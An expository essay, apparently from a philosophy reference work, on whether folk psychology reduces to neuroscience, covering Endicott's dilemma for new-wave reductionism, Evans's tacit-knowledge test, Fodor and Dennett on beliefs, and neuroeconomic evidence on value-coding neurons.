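Endicott concludes that the image is a joint product of both theories, and that part of a term's meaning may come from its history. This is a fair objection to Churchland's requirement but less of a problem for the identity itself. Once geneticists have found a cistron, they can recognise it by its DNA sequence. Neuroscientists could likewise use folk psychology to find the state that corresponds to wanting, as long as they could then recognise it without asking what the person wants.

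### Endicott's dilemma

Bickle called the approach he shared with Churchland and Clifford Hooker, who published a similar model in 1981, the "new wave". Its supporters thought it had a great advantage over Nagel's account. Because neuroscientists would deduce the image from neuroscience alone, they would need no bridge laws, and so it wouldn't matter if multiple realizability or Davidson's arguments ruled bridge laws out. Endicott argues that bridge laws return anyway. Applied to folk psychology, his argument runs as follows:

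1. If folk psychology closely fits its neural image, then its properties, such as wanting water, are identical with neural properties.
2. If those properties are identical, then there are bridge laws of the form "someone wants water if and only if she is in neural state *W*".
3. There are no such bridge laws, because mental states are multiply realizable.
4. So folk psychology doesn't closely fit its neural image.

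On the new-wave model, theories that fit badly are candidates for replacement. Endicott concludes that new-wave reductionists must either give up reductionism and accept that folk psychology is irreducible, or accept that beliefs and desires do not exist.

Churchland himself supplied the first premise when he wrote that a smooth reduction justifies identity claims. Bickle could reject it and say that even a perfect fit shows nothing about what exists. Endicott (2001) considers this reply in *Post-Structuralist Angst* and thinks it would be disastrous. Bickle introduced ontological links to answer Schaffner, and some of those links are identities. Keeping them brings back the bridge laws, but without them he cannot distinguish a reduction from the likeness between the spring and the circuit.

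The second premise is hard to deny, since if wanting water is being in state *W*, nobody can want water without being in *W*, or be in *W* without wanting water. In correspondence with Endicott, Bickle suggested that only the deduction of the image belongs to the reduction and that conclusions about what exists come later. Endicott compares this to a smuggler who says he only meant there was no contraband on his *person*. He adds that deducing the image has no bearing on the old theory unless we compare the two. Bickle's distinction does matter to how we discover a bridge law, because we could infer the law from the reduction instead of assuming it beforehand. But critics who appeal to multiple realizability deny that the law is true, however we arrive at it.

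The third premise is much easier to question. The evidence about how much human brains vary is mixed, so a bridge law restricted to humans might still be true. Endicott's argument therefore doesn't rule out a smooth reduction, but it does show that Churchland's model can't bypass the question of whether mental kinds match neural kinds.

Bickle replies that multiple realizability is no obstacle to reduction. In his formal version of the model, a reduction is a set of pairs, each made up of a system described by the new theory and a system described by the old one. Many different systems in the new theory can be paired with the same system in the old.

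Many-to-one pairing is harmless for gases. The molecules of a gas at 300 K can be arranged in countless ways, but all these arrangements have the same average molecular energy, so we can still identify temperature with a single molecular property. Fodor objected that the different physical realizers of a mental state may share no such property. If he is right, Bickle can still call the pairing a reduction, but it won't support the claim that wanting is a neural property. Endicott points out that opponents of reduction have accepted such pairings for forty years.

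### Is there a middle ground?

Churchland allowed for many cases between a perfect fit and none, so placing folk psychology somewhere in the middle might avoid the dilemma. Wright (2000) reports in *Eliminativist Undercurrents in the New Wave Model of Psychoneural Reduction* that Bickle predicted such a middle case, in which mental states would be neither identified with neural states nor discarded as phlogiston was. Bickle thought folk psychology was roughly right about the pattern of causes and effects among mental states but wrong that those states are structured like sentences.

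Endicott answers that part of a theory may survive while another part goes, but the middle of the scale offers no third option for any single property. If wanting water is a real property, it either is or isn't identical with a neural one, and if it isn't real, nobody has ever wanted water. Wright thinks the scale rests on a category mistake, because it puts elimination at the end of a range of more or less smooth reductions, though elimination doesn't come in degrees. Endicott had already objected to calling an outright replacement a bumpy reduction.

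A gradual change can have an abrupt result, as when water warms steadily and then boils. So although existence doesn't come in degrees, perhaps the fit between two theories can worsen gradually until, at some point, we should stop believing in what the old theory describes. That point is hard to find. Bickle devised a measure of how far we have to stretch two theories to make them fit, and he reports that it puts the well-known historical cases in a sensible order, but we can't tell from the order where belief should stop. Even the standard example is unsettled. Churchland treats temperature as a nearly perfect case of identity, whereas Bickle says that the heat of classical thermodynamics "isn't quite" mean molecular energy, at least for any finite collection of molecules.

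Churchland also came to think of theories less as sets of sentences than as patterns of activation in the networks of people's brains. Endicott argues that this creates new problems for Churchland's model, even if it might seem to remove the need for bridge laws, which are sentences. Churchland had required scientists to deduce the image, but a network that recognises a prototype isn't deducing anything from rules. He had also required them to build the image without the old theory's concepts. In a brain, this would presumably mean that the pattern for the image never overlaps with the pattern for folk psychology, and whether they overlap would depend on how each person happened to be trained.

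Scientists publish their theories in sentences, whatever form those theories take in their heads. So if wanting water is identical with some neural property, and scientists have words for both, they can state the bridge law.

### Hooker's token reduction

For cases where the kinds don't match, Hooker instead proposed *token reductions*. Electrical engineers call many different circuits amplifiers, and no single physical structure is common to all of them. In a token reduction, each particular amplifier is identical with some particular physical system, although being an amplifier is not identical with any one physical kind. Bickle adopted this proposal for psychology, where it would cover humans, chimpanzees, androids and silicon-based aliens.

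Endicott thinks the resemblance between this view and Davidson's and Fodor's is misleading, because Davidson and Fodor allow a mental property alongside the physical one, whereas Hooker and Bickle reject irreducible mental properties. Hooker wrote that in these cases there is no single property that all the instances share, and Bickle concluded that the functional terms "fail to denote". Endicott objects that if there is no such property as wanting water, there are no instances of it to identify with anything, just as no event in a burning log is identical with a release of phlogiston. He concludes that this token reduction is really elimination. Wright similarly calls Bickle's whole programme "eliminativism in disguise".

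Endicott also argues that Hooker's reasoning proves too much. If it shows that wanting doesn't exist, it also shows that amplifiers don't, and nobody thinks electrical engineers are wrong to believe in amplifiers.

The charge seems right about the shared property but too strong about people. Jade is two different minerals, but there is still jade in museums. Hooker also allowed that we could reinterpret some functional terms so that they refer to physical properties. "She wants water" could then be true of the neighbour because of one neural property and true of her husband because of another. What we would lose is any property they have in common, and with it the obvious explanation of why one rule works for both of them. (Hooker himself later defended a form of naturalism that Endicott describes as compatible with several kinds of dualism.)

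### Keeping a theory that doesn't reduce

Endicott blames the dilemma on an assumption shared by Schaffner and the new wave, that a theory's place on the spectrum from reduction to replacement depends on how similar it is to its image in the reducing theory. A theory whose kinds cut across physical kinds will be very different from anything derived from physics, so it ends up near the replacement end, where phlogiston theory is. But the kinds of economics also cut across physical kinds, and it would be strange to stop believing in money for that reason.

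Endicott therefore proposes to place theories by how they are connected to a more basic theory, which gives three main possibilities:

- **Reduction.** Kinds in the old theory, or in a corrected version of it, are identical with kinds in the new one. Each particular instance is then identical with an instance of the matching kind.
- **Reception.** The kinds are not identical, but the new theory's properties determine the old theory's properties, and particular things in the old theory are identical with particular things in the new one. Scientists keep the old theory.
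- **Replacement.** Very few of the old theory's terms, whether for kinds or for particular things, connect with anything in the new theory. Scientists give up both the kinds and their instances.

Endicott's middle category allows beliefs to be real without reducing as a kind, but folk psychology may not belong in it. Neuroscientists might fail to find any particular state that is the neighbour's belief, and Marcus would deny that any such particular exists. The category is also meant to describe what exists, so a theory could qualify for it without anyone having explained why its rules make good predictions.

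A neural analogue could supply that explanation. Engineers can explain why each amplifier amplifies by tracing the signal through its parts, even though a valve and a transistor work differently. Suppose neuroscientists similarly found that each person's brain has states that follow a neural analogue of the prediction rules, though the states differ between brains. The analogue would explain why the rules work for each person. Token identities would connect that explanation to the person's own beliefs and desires, rather than to something that merely runs in parallel with them. The result would be less unified than the reduction of temperature, but much better supported than a claim based only on a resemblance between equations.

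### From theories to experiments

By 2012 Bickle had lost interest in comparing theories. He still thought the formal work was useful for describing the end products of long scientific development, but he doubted that psychology or neuroscience had reached that stage. He was particularly impressed by William Bechtel's criticism that models of reduction require a far more complete lower-level theory than biologists ever produce. Biologists find out how a protein folds and what it binds to under a narrow range of conditions, and have little reason to work out what it would do under all others. Bickle thought Bechtel had exaggerated what a reduction needs, but agreed that there was a problem. Churchland's image has to be derived from a theory, and neuroscientists may not have one of the right sort.

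Bickle looked instead at what neuroscientists do when they claim to have explained a mental ability in terms of molecules. He found that they *intervene* on a molecular or cellular mechanism and then *track* the effects on behaviour. He illustrated this with a 1997 experiment by Ted Abel and colleagues in Eric Kandel's laboratory on how new memories become lasting.

When activity strengthens a connection between neurons, the early stage needs no new proteins. For the strengthening to last, the cells have to switch on certain genes and make new proteins, and an enzyme called PKA helps to start this process. Abel and colleagues bred mice that made too much of the part of PKA that inhibits the enzyme. The change affected the hippocampus strongly and the amygdala much less. If lasting memories depend on PKA, these mice should form normal short-term memories but have trouble keeping the ones that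 depend on the hippocampus.

The researchers put each mouse in an unfamiliar box for two minutes, played a tone for thirty seconds and gave the mouse an electric shock through the floor. Mice freeze when they are afraid. Some mice went back into the box after an hour or a day, which tests a memory that depends on the hippocampus. Others heard the tone in their home cages, which tests a memory that depends on the amygdala. The altered mice froze for about as long as their normal littermates when they returned to the box after an hour, but for less than half as long after a day. Their responses to the tone were normal at both times, so the change had not made them deaf, fearless or unable to freeze.

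Bickle regards results like this as reductions of mind to molecules. One objection is that a molecule can affect memory without being part of what memory is. Cutting off a mouse's oxygen would also ruin its memory, but the oxygen supply isn't part of what remembering is. Bickle's short reply, which he admits is unsatisfying, is that if neuroscientists don't draw this distinction in their work, philosophers shouldn't insist on it. His longer reply is that neuroscientists use many control experiments to separate relevant molecules from irrelevant ones, including irrelevant ones that are just as active in the same neurons. He concedes that this is "not quite" the distinction philosophers were asking for.

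Intervention provides evidence about causes that a match of structure doesn't. Changing the resistor has no effect on the weight, which is good evidence that the circuit doesn't make it bounce, whereas changing PKA affects what the mouse does a day later. But the PKA experiment contains nothing that resembles a prediction rule. It connects one step in a molecular pathway with one kind of memory, and doesn't explain why an animal that wants water, and believes there is some to the left, goes left. Bickle no longer expects psychology to supply rules that need explaining. On his account, psychologists describe behaviour and leave causal explanation to neuroscientists.

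Neuroscientists could use the same method to test an analogue of the rules. Suppose they had found a candidate neural state for wanting water and another for believing that water is on the left. They could weaken the first in a thirsty animal and see whether the animal stops seeking water, wherever it believes the water is. They could then leave the first alone, change the second so that it corresponds to believing that the water is on the right, and see whether the animal turns right instead.

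## When does a system follow the rules that predict it?

The experiment on the thirsty animal would test for separate states of wanting and believing that combine to produce movement. But an animal could move exactly as the rule predicts without having any such states. Planets fit Kepler's laws closely, for example, though no planet has an inner state that represents an ellipse. If people fit the rules of folk psychology only in this way, a neuroscientist would find no structure in their brains that mirrors the rules, even though the rules would still predict their behavior.

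### Two travellers

In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans used a tiny invented language to distinguish fitting a set of rules from having an inner organisation that matches them. His example can be adapted to goals and beliefs. Suppose that every morning a traveller has one of ten goals, each to reach a different place in her city, and one of ten beliefs about means, such as that only the trams are running today. If she wants to reach the harbour and believes that only the trams are running, she takes a tram to the harbour. Ten goals and ten beliefs give a hundred such predictions.

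At least two designs would make all hundred predictions come true. In the first, the traveller looks at her diary and the travel news, which together trigger one of a hundred entries in a table. The entry for harbour-and-tram sends her to the harbour by tram, and it is independent of the entry for harbour-and-ferry. The second design needs only twenty states, ten for goals and ten for beliefs, and a single mechanism for combining them. The diary activates one goal state, the news activates one belief state, and the mechanism combines the two.

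Someone who watched the two travellers for years could not tell them apart. But the second has one state that helps cause every trip to the harbour, whatever she travels on, while the first has only ten separate entries. Philosophers disagree about whether the first traveller ever *wants* to go to the harbour, because they disagree about how much inner structure folk psychology requires.

### Causes that keep in step with logic

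Jerry Fodor set the highest standard for counting a system as following rules. In his 1987 book *Psychosemantics* he defended Intentional Realism, which Dennett sums up in his *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics* (1988) as the view that beliefs and desires are real, "causally involved, determinately contentful states". Fodor was struck by a parallel between how thoughts cause one another and how their contents are logically related. Someone who believes that either the trams or the ferries are running, and then hears that the ferries aren't, will usually come to believe that the trams are. The first two beliefs cause the third, and their contents also imply its content. It isn't obvious why causal relations between brain states should match the logical relations between the contents of thoughts.

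Computers suggested an explanation. An engineer can build a machine that writes "Q" whenever it holds the strings "P or Q" and "not P". The machine responds only to the shapes of the strings, but if the first two are true, so is "Q". Fodor thought that brains contain something like sentences and that thinking works this way. *Does Semantics Run the Psyche* (2015) treats this view as a dogma and describes it as the idea that attitudes have their effects through a "semantically sensitive syntax".

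Fodor didn't require the rules to be written down in the brain. An adding machine contains no statement of the rules of addition, which are built into its wiring, but it must contain something that stands for the numbers it adds. The table traveller fails by this standard, since nothing in her stands for the harbour apart from any particular way of getting there. The second traveller does better, but Fodor also thought that thoughts have reusable parts, as sentences do. Reusable parts would explain why anyone who can think that the harbour is north of the market can also think that the market is north of the harbour, which twenty states without parts wouldn't explain.

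The parallel is a riskier claim for Fodor than for many philosophers. If causal roles help to define beliefs, as they do for Lewis, the definition guarantees some agreement between causes and logic. But Fodor held that a concept gets its content from its links with things in the environment, a theory that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* calls informational atomism. He denied that a belief gets its content mainly from its causal role, and was even willing to accept that a creature could think that three is a prime number and never think anything else. So his theory of content doesn't guarantee that thoughts interact sensibly. If they do, that is a contingent fact about brains.

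Dennett complains that Fodor never shows that the usefulness of belief talk makes so demanding a theory true. Fodor's opening chapter ends by suggesting that we had better try to hold on to beliefs and desires because we don't know how to give them up. Dennett still recommends the theory as a research strategy, because geneticists learned a great deal by treating Mendel's genes as real pieces of DNA and could hardly have discovered the mismatches between the two otherwise.

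### A pattern in behaviour

Dennett himself asks for much less in *Real Patterns* (1991). He begins with printed frames, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. A program fills each row with alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, which produces five black squares, and adds a varying amount of random noise. Describing a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. If there isn't much noise, giving the rule for the squares and listing the exceptions takes fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

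Folk psychology saves effort on a much larger scale. Anyone can predict that a man will duck if we throw a brick at him, but it would be hopeless to work this out by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and then the signals through his nerves. Dennett thinks this makes beliefs "quite real enough to call real". On his view the table traveller has beliefs and desires too, because ten places, ten kinds of transport and one rule describe her hundred trips as briefly as they describe the other traveller's.

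Fodor would expect a clean pattern in behaviour to come from a clean pattern in the brain, partly hidden by noise. Dennett replies by producing the squares in another way. He scatters black dots thickly around five centres and thinly in between. He then repeatedly places a small window, three dots high, at random on the frame and gives every dot inside it the majority colour. The blurred bands gradually acquire sharp edges, though no step specifies where an edge should go. Dennett and Churchland suspect that beliefs similarly look sharp because words are discrete, so a complicated brain state seems definite once a person puts it into words.

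The second process more often puts an edge one dot too early or too late. Dennett grants this, but thinks it can be rational to ignore the difference and use the simplest description. That seems right for someone who only wants to predict the next dot, but it doesn't help explain why the predictions succeed, which is what Churchland wanted from a reduction.

Churchland also denied that predictive success shows that beliefs exist. According to Rockwell, Churchland pointed out that people could predict much of the behaviour of metals and ores by appealing to alchemical essences, which do not exist. Dennett could answer that chemists found a better pattern that was still practical to use. He doubts that neuroscientists will find one that competes with folk psychology in daily life, because greater accuracy would require so much calculation. But this is a better reason to keep using folk psychology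 than to think it is true.

Dennett accepts that, on his view, two observers could interpret a woman called Ella differently and both predict her well. The observers, Brown and Jones, might still disagree about one of the most important decisions of her life. If she does what Brown expected, Jones can put his mistake down to noise, as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described her real beliefs, provided Fodor is wrong about what produces the pattern. If Ella were built like the second traveller, her goal states could favour one interpretation over the other.

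### Filling the everyday roles

In 1990, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit defended folk psychology against eliminativists from a position between Fodor's and Dennett's. On their account, people have beliefs and desires if they have states that fill the causal roles in the everyday theory. The states needn't resemble sentences, and neuroscientists needn't find it natural to classify them together. Jackson and Pettit thought we already have excellent evidence that something fills these roles, because people behave as they would if something did. In the same way, a driver who finds that her car slows whenever she presses a pedal can be confident that something connects the pedal to the wheels, even if she has never heard of hydraulics.

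The table traveller shows that the inference from behaviour can fail. She acts as if a single state played the role of wanting to reach the harbour, combining with any belief about transport to produce the right trip, but no single state does. Ned Block made a similar point in 1981 with an imaginary machine that converses like an intelligent person only because its programmers have stored every sensible conversation up to a certain length.

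Jackson and Pettit could reply that such a table would never fit inside a head. Suppose someone's actions depend on just 300 independent beliefs, each of which she either has or lacks. A complete table would need 2³⁰⁰ entries, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Brains must therefore reuse the same states in many situations.

That rules out the table, but not every rival to folk psychology. A third traveller might have one state that contributes to harbour trips by water and market trips by land, another that contributes to harbour trips by land and library trips by water, and so on. She could get everywhere she should with far fewer than a hundred states, though none of them would play the role of a desire or a belief. To know that her states fill the everyday roles, we need to know *which* cases share a state.

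### Propositions as numbers

In 1979 Churchland compared "believes that the trams are running" with phrases such as "has a mass of 5 kilograms". *Measurement-Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes* names Field, Stalnaker, Dennett and Davidson among the other philosophers who began to develop this comparison in the late 1970s and early 1980s. A stone with a mass of 5 kilograms doesn't have the number 5 inside it. Numbers are useful for describing stones because relations between the numbers match relations between the stones. If one stone outweighs another, it gets a larger number, and if *a* and *b* together balance *c*, then

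*m*(*a*) + *m*(*b*) = *m*(*c*)

where *m* is the mass we assign to each stone. A map that preserves relations in this way is a *homomorphism*. It differs from an isomorphism in that it can assign the same number to many stones.

On the measurement view, we use propositions to index people's states, as we use numbers to index masses. In *Elaboration and Explication of the Proposed Measurement-Theoretic Account* (2007), Robert Matthews treats statements about beliefs and desires as representations of internal states that have effects. The statement and the state needn't share a structure. Twelve is three times four, but that doesn't mean a 12-kilogram stone has three parts. Glauer (2015), in *The Semantic Reading of Propositionality and Its Relation to Cognitive-Representational Explanations*, concludes that we can't infer anything about cognitive structure from the form of these statements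 alone. We may need propositions to describe a person even if they play no part in her psychology.

This removes one of Fodor's reasons for expecting sentences in the brain, but the map still has to preserve something. If it pairs propositions with separate inner states, then the state indexed by "I am at the harbour" and the one indexed by "only the trams are running" must together produce a tram trip to the harbour, and likewise for the other ninety-nine pairs. The second traveller has states that fit this map, but the table traveller doesn't, because it has an entry for harbour-and-tram and no state for the harbour alone. If the map instead describes what a person is disposed to do, it fits both travellers. Matthews seems closer to this second reading in *The Measure of Mind*, where he takes attitudes to be aptitudes for thought and behaviour rather than entities in the mind. The measurement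 view therefore leaves the amount of inner structure open until we say what is being measured.

Features of a scale can also mislead. Water at 20 °C isn't twice as hot as water at 10 °C, because the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary. Green (1999), in *Attitude ascription's affinity to measurement*, uses this point to argue against the measurement view that if being related to a proposition is only an artefact of how we represent people, then so are belief and desire. The division between wanting and believing could be a feature of our scale rather than of the traveller. We could rule that out for her by showing that we can change what she wants without changing her beliefs about transport.

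Mappings may also be too easy to find. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any object can be interpreted as running almost any program. Matthews and Dresner respond in *Measurement and Computational Skepticism* that similar reasoning would undermine the measurement of ordinary physical magnitudes, and they conclude that the reasoning is flawed. Stones have masses because they interact with balances and with one another in the right ways, not because someone has assigned numbers to them.

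### One state for many cases

Evans's invented language has ten names and ten predicates, which make a hundred sentences, including one that means that John is bald. One theory of the language uses a hundred axioms, each stating the meaning of one sentence. Another has twenty axioms for the names and predicates and one for combining them. Each sentence gets the same meaning from both theories, and a speaker may be unable to state either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, philosophers use the term *tacit knowledge* for knowledge that speakers can rarely express and that is largely inaccessible to consciousness. What could make it true that a speaker tacitly knows one theory and not the other?

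Evans looked for the answer in the causes of her understanding. If she uses the second theory, a single state helps to explain why she understands all ten sentences about John. Once she knows the predicates, she should then gain the ability to understand all ten at the same time, and she could lose it for all ten at once. Martin Davies generalized this into the requirement that where a theory derives many results from a common axiom, a common causal state should explain the corresponding abilities.

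The same test works for folk psychology. Under the prediction rule, the traveller makes all ten harbour trips because she wants to reach the harbour. If she is organised as the rule describes, one state should help to cause all ten trips. Destroying that state should make all ten predictions fail, whereas destroying one entry in the table should make only one fail. Davies's version also distinguishes a design in which all the goal states use a single combining mechanism from one in which each goal state has its own copy, even though both designs respond to damage in the same way.

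| Change | Table | Shared mechanism | A copy for each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy one entry or goal state | 1 prediction fails | 10 fail | 10 fail |
| Add an eleventh place | 10 new entries | 1 new state | 1 new state and a copy |
| Revise how goals and beliefs combine | 100 revisions | 1 revision | 10 revisions |

Damage to a belief state should also spoil ten predictions, those for one kind of transport to every destination. Losing both the harbour state and the tram state should spoil nineteen, because one trip depends on both. Random damage to the table would be very unlikely to produce these patterns. If ten of its hundred entries failed at random, the chance that all ten would share a destination or a kind of transport would be about 1 in 870 billion.

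Damage in a real brain isn't random, though. The table's ten harbour entries might lie side by side and depend on the same blood vessel, so one clot could destroy them all. A better test is to change the state instead of destroying it, because a clot couldn't redirect each of ten separate entries correctly. If we switched the second traveller's goal state from harbour to market, she should go to the market by tram on a tram day and by ferry on a ferry day.

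The intervention also has to come late enough in the chain of causes. Both travellers must read the word "harbour" in their diaries, so being unable to read it would spoil ten trips for either of them. The intervention must therefore test whether those trips still share a cause after the traveller has read the diary and the news.

A common cause in the past isn't enough to pass the Evans and Davies test either. Whoever wrote the table may have used the prediction rule to fill in all hundred entries. The rule would then explain why the entries agree, but no state of the traveller would connect them now. Dennett emphasises that selection can produce regularities like this, since good designs survive. The principles of aerodynamics help explain the shape of a bird's wing without being represented anywhere in the bird. Evolution might similarly have given animals many separate habits that fit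 the rule about wanting and believing.

### Partial and distributed encoding

Real people are unlikely to follow the rule always or never. The second traveller may have taken the tram to the harbour so often that the news about trams now sends her there automatically whenever she sees "harbour" in her diary. Damage to her goal state would then spoil nine trips and leave the habitual one intact. She follows the rule on nine kinds of trip, and on the tenth her behaviour merely fits it. The test can therefore give different results for different parts of someone's behaviour, and one successful prediction doesn't tell us which process produced the behaviour.

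Distributed encoding is a harder case. Suppose two units in the traveller's brain jointly represent her goal. When she wants to reach the harbour, both are at +1. When she wants to reach the market, the first is at +1 and the second at −1. Neither unit represents the harbour by itself. If we silence the second, the two goals become indistinguishable, and trips to both places go wrong. With thousands of units and many more goals, losing one unit might make every trip slightly less reliable. A researcher who only destroyed units one at a time could conclude that the traveller had no separate goals.

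That conclusion would confuse a state with a part. If we switch the second unit from +1 to −1 while she wants to reach the harbour, the pattern for the harbour becomes the pattern for the market, and all ten trips should change their destination together. The common cause is the whole pattern. (Researchers can make changes of this kind far more precisely in language models than in people.)

But a distributed pattern should count as one state only if the rest of the system responds to it as a unit. If any pattern could count, the test would be too easy to pass. We could define the table traveller's "harbour state" as having all ten harbour entries intact, but nothing else in her responds to the ten as a group, and we would have to rewrite all ten to redirect her trips. In the second traveller, the combining mechanism responds to the harbour pattern itself, whichever kind of transport she believes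 is running.

Finding such patterns may take a lot of work. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* observes that patterns of activation in a network have no natural reading as attitudes towards contents. It concludes, as Horgan and Woodward do, that a poor match wouldn't by itself make folk psychology false. A network that is hard to interpret may still have separate goals and beliefs that a better method would find.

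Someone who fails the test may still have beliefs. Bogdan (2015) argues that everyday psychology is a social practice for sharing information from and about other people, not a primitive theory of what goes on inside them, and so isn't committed to any particular architecture of the mind. If so, the table traveller can want to go to the harbour, but the explanation of why the rule predicts her so well must cite a hundred separate entries and whatever put them there.

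Passing the damage test also doesn't show that someone has beliefs. Evans devised it for tacit knowledge of language, and he didn't think such knowledge consisted of beliefs. He thought a belief must be available for many different projects. Someone who believes that a substance is poisonous can avoid it, warn a friend about it or use it to kill an enemy. Similarly, if the traveller believes that only the trams are running, she should also be able to tell a stranger so and be surprised to see a ferry leave. A state that only made her take trams could pass the test without being a belief.

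## Do brains contain the quantities that belief–desire prediction uses?

Neuroscientists who study choice seldom look for beliefs and desires under those names. They look for two quantities from decision theory: the *value* an animal places on an outcome, and the *probability* it assigns to that outcome. In the standard theory, an agent takes the action *K* with the highest expected value, which is

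EV(*K*) = Σ P(*o* | *K*) × V(*o*)

Here V(*o*) is the value of an outcome *o*, P(*o* | *K*) is how likely the agent thinks *o* is if she does *K*, and Σ means we add up the results for every possible outcome. Suppose the neighbour values catching her bus at 10, missing it at 0, and the effort of running at −2. If she thinks running gives her a 60 per cent chance of catching the bus and walking gives her 10 per cent, then running is worth 0.6 × 10 − 2, or 4, and walking is worth 1, so the theory predicts that she will run.

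Value and probability are simpler, technical versions of desire and belief. An animal's value for a drink is one number, whereas people want and believe indefinitely many things, with logical relations among them. So if neuroscientists found both quantities in the brain, they would have part of an image of a simplified prediction rule, not of folk psychology as a whole.

### Neurons that track value

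In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. They inferred the juices' relative value from these choices. If a monkey takes one drop of grape juice about as often as three drops of apple juice (the figures are invented), then one drop of grape is worth three of apple, and every offer can be placed on a single scale of value. The firing of some neurons varied with value on this scale. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* (2022) distinguishes three groups of cells in the area: one tracks the value of an individual offer, another tracks which juice the monkey chose, and the third tracks the value of the chosen juice.

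The value signals did not depend on whether a juice was on the left or the right, or on the movement the monkey made to get it. This matters because the prediction rule separates what someone wants from what she believes will get it. A monkey that wants grape juice should be in the same state of wanting whichever way it has to move.

Neuroscience News' *New Insight Into How Brain Neurons Influence Choices* describes the finding as the first concrete evidence of a calculation that economists had assumed since the eighteenth century. But Padoa-Schioppa and Assad had found only a correlation, and could not yet show that the monkeys' choices depended on this calculation.

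The cells don't support a simple type identity either. The laboratory later found that neurons which had tracked the value of grape juice tracked the value of kiwi punch when the monkey faced a new pair of drinks. WashU Medicine quotes one of the researchers as saying, "There is no such thing as a grape juice cell." A cell takes on a role for as long as an option is available. So even within one monkey, we can't identify wanting grape juice with the firing of a fixed set of neurons, although the role itself recurs. In people, the evidence for a match across individuals is coarser still, because it shows a shared brain region, which doesn't establish a shared neural state. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) describes scanning studies in which the same frontal region tracked the value of money, smells, tastes and faces, and one in which it tracked the rate at which people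 traded money for a look at an attractive face.

### From "as if" to "because"

Economists have usually avoided claims about what happens in the head. Milton Friedman compared people making choices to a good billiards player, who makes shots as if he had mastered geometry. According to a review on the forum LessWrong, Paul Glimcher's *Foundations of Neuroeconomic Analysis* describes how a theory of "because" is replacing the old theory of "as if".

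Much of Glimcher's evidence comes from eye movements. In monkeys, activity in a part of the parietal cortex that helps trigger these movements rises with both the probability and the size of the reward for looking at a target. This signal seems to correspond to the expected value of a movement, EV(*K*), which combines P and V, so a brain could contain it without separate states for what the animal wants and what it expects. The orbitofrontal signals are better candidates for V alone.

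*The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* reports that Glimcher defines subjective value as the average firing rate of certain groups of neurons. Under this definition, the claim that people choose what they value most could be false, whereas it would be nearly trivial if we inferred values from choices alone. But the definition doesn't provide a bridge law from firing rates to desire.

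### The case against a value signal

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) argue that none of this requires the brain to compute value. By "value" they mean a single number for an option's worth, on a scale that covers every kind of good and doesn't depend on the other options available. They accept that brains can compute such numbers when necessary, but deny that brains do so by default.

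A general objection to the evidence for neurons that encode value is that experimenters infer value from choices, so anything that influences choice will correlate with the inferred value. For example, a better juice attracts more attention, makes the animal more alert and speeds up its movements. Neurons that respond to any of these would look like neurons that encode value.

They also suggest that some cells may encode *which* option is present, not how good it is. Such a cell could seem to encode value by chance. If a neuron responded to three juices at three arbitrary rates, two of the six possible orders would match the order of value, one rising and one falling, so the chance of a match would be one in three. Researchers do find neurons whose firing rises with value and others whose firing falls with it, but most have no relation to value. The worry is weaker for experiments with many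 combinations of juice and amount, since with six offers the chance falls to 1 in 360.

Another difficulty is that many of the signals depend on which alternatives are available. In a 1999 experiment by Léon Tremblay and Wolfram Schultz, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv conclude that such signals reflect the result of a comparison, whereas a value signal should be an input to one. Defenders can reply that neurons have a limited range of firing rates and adjust it to the current offers, as someone might switch a scale from kilograms to grams. Some studies have also found signals that stay the same when the alternatives change. Glimcher, for one, never claimed that the brain measures value absolutely.

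Hayden and Niv suggest instead that animals learn directly what to do. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. One well-known learning algorithm strengthens an action when the result is better than expected and weakens it when the result is worse. It may end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0, so the animal takes the third action. Nobody could tell from these strengths that the fourth action is just as good as the third or that the second is better than the first. Such an animal is like the traveller who acts from a table of trips and has no state for wanting to reach the harbour.

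The best evidence that people sometimes learn this way comes from a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues. Participants learned which of two options won more often, and separately which of two others lost less often. They then chose between the worse option of the winning pair and the better option of the losing pair. They tended to pick the second, although it sometimes lost and never won. They seem to have learned which option to prefer within each pair, but not what each option was worth. Someone who predicted their choices from their desire for rewards and their knowledge of the odds would have been wrong.

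But stored preferences can't explain everything. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) describes orbitofrontal neurons that respond to the smell associated with a juice and respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of that juice. Its desire for the juice also weakens at that point. A purely habitual animal would keep choosing the juice until it learned otherwise, unless thirst were one of the inputs to its habits.

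### Replies, old and new

Piantadosi and Hayden (2015), in *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, pointed out that choices alone can't confirm that a chooser computes values. Padoa-Schioppa (2015) replied in a commentary that there is also evidence beyond choices. Neurons in two frontal areas encode value, and damage to those areas selectively disrupts people's economic decisions.

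Hayden and Niv proposed a harder test. If neurons represent value, they should respond to two pictures shown together, each promising 0.1 ml of juice, much as they respond to a different picture that promises 0.2 ml, even if the animal has never seen the two together before. If the neurons instead encoded the identity of the pictures, there would be no reason to expect this similarity. Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tried the test.

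The most recent evidence comes from an experiment similar to this test. In *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom*, Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo (2026) tested an axiom of expected utility theory in two macaques. According to this axiom, if an animal prefers a large drink to a medium one and a medium one to a small one, then some gamble between the large and the small should be exactly as good as the medium one for certain. The researchers used each monkey's choices to find the gamble at which it was indifferent. They then recorded from neurons in the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, while the monkeys saw cues for probability and amount with no choice to make. The neurons' responses to the gamble and to the certain medium drink became equal at the point where the monkey was indifferent.

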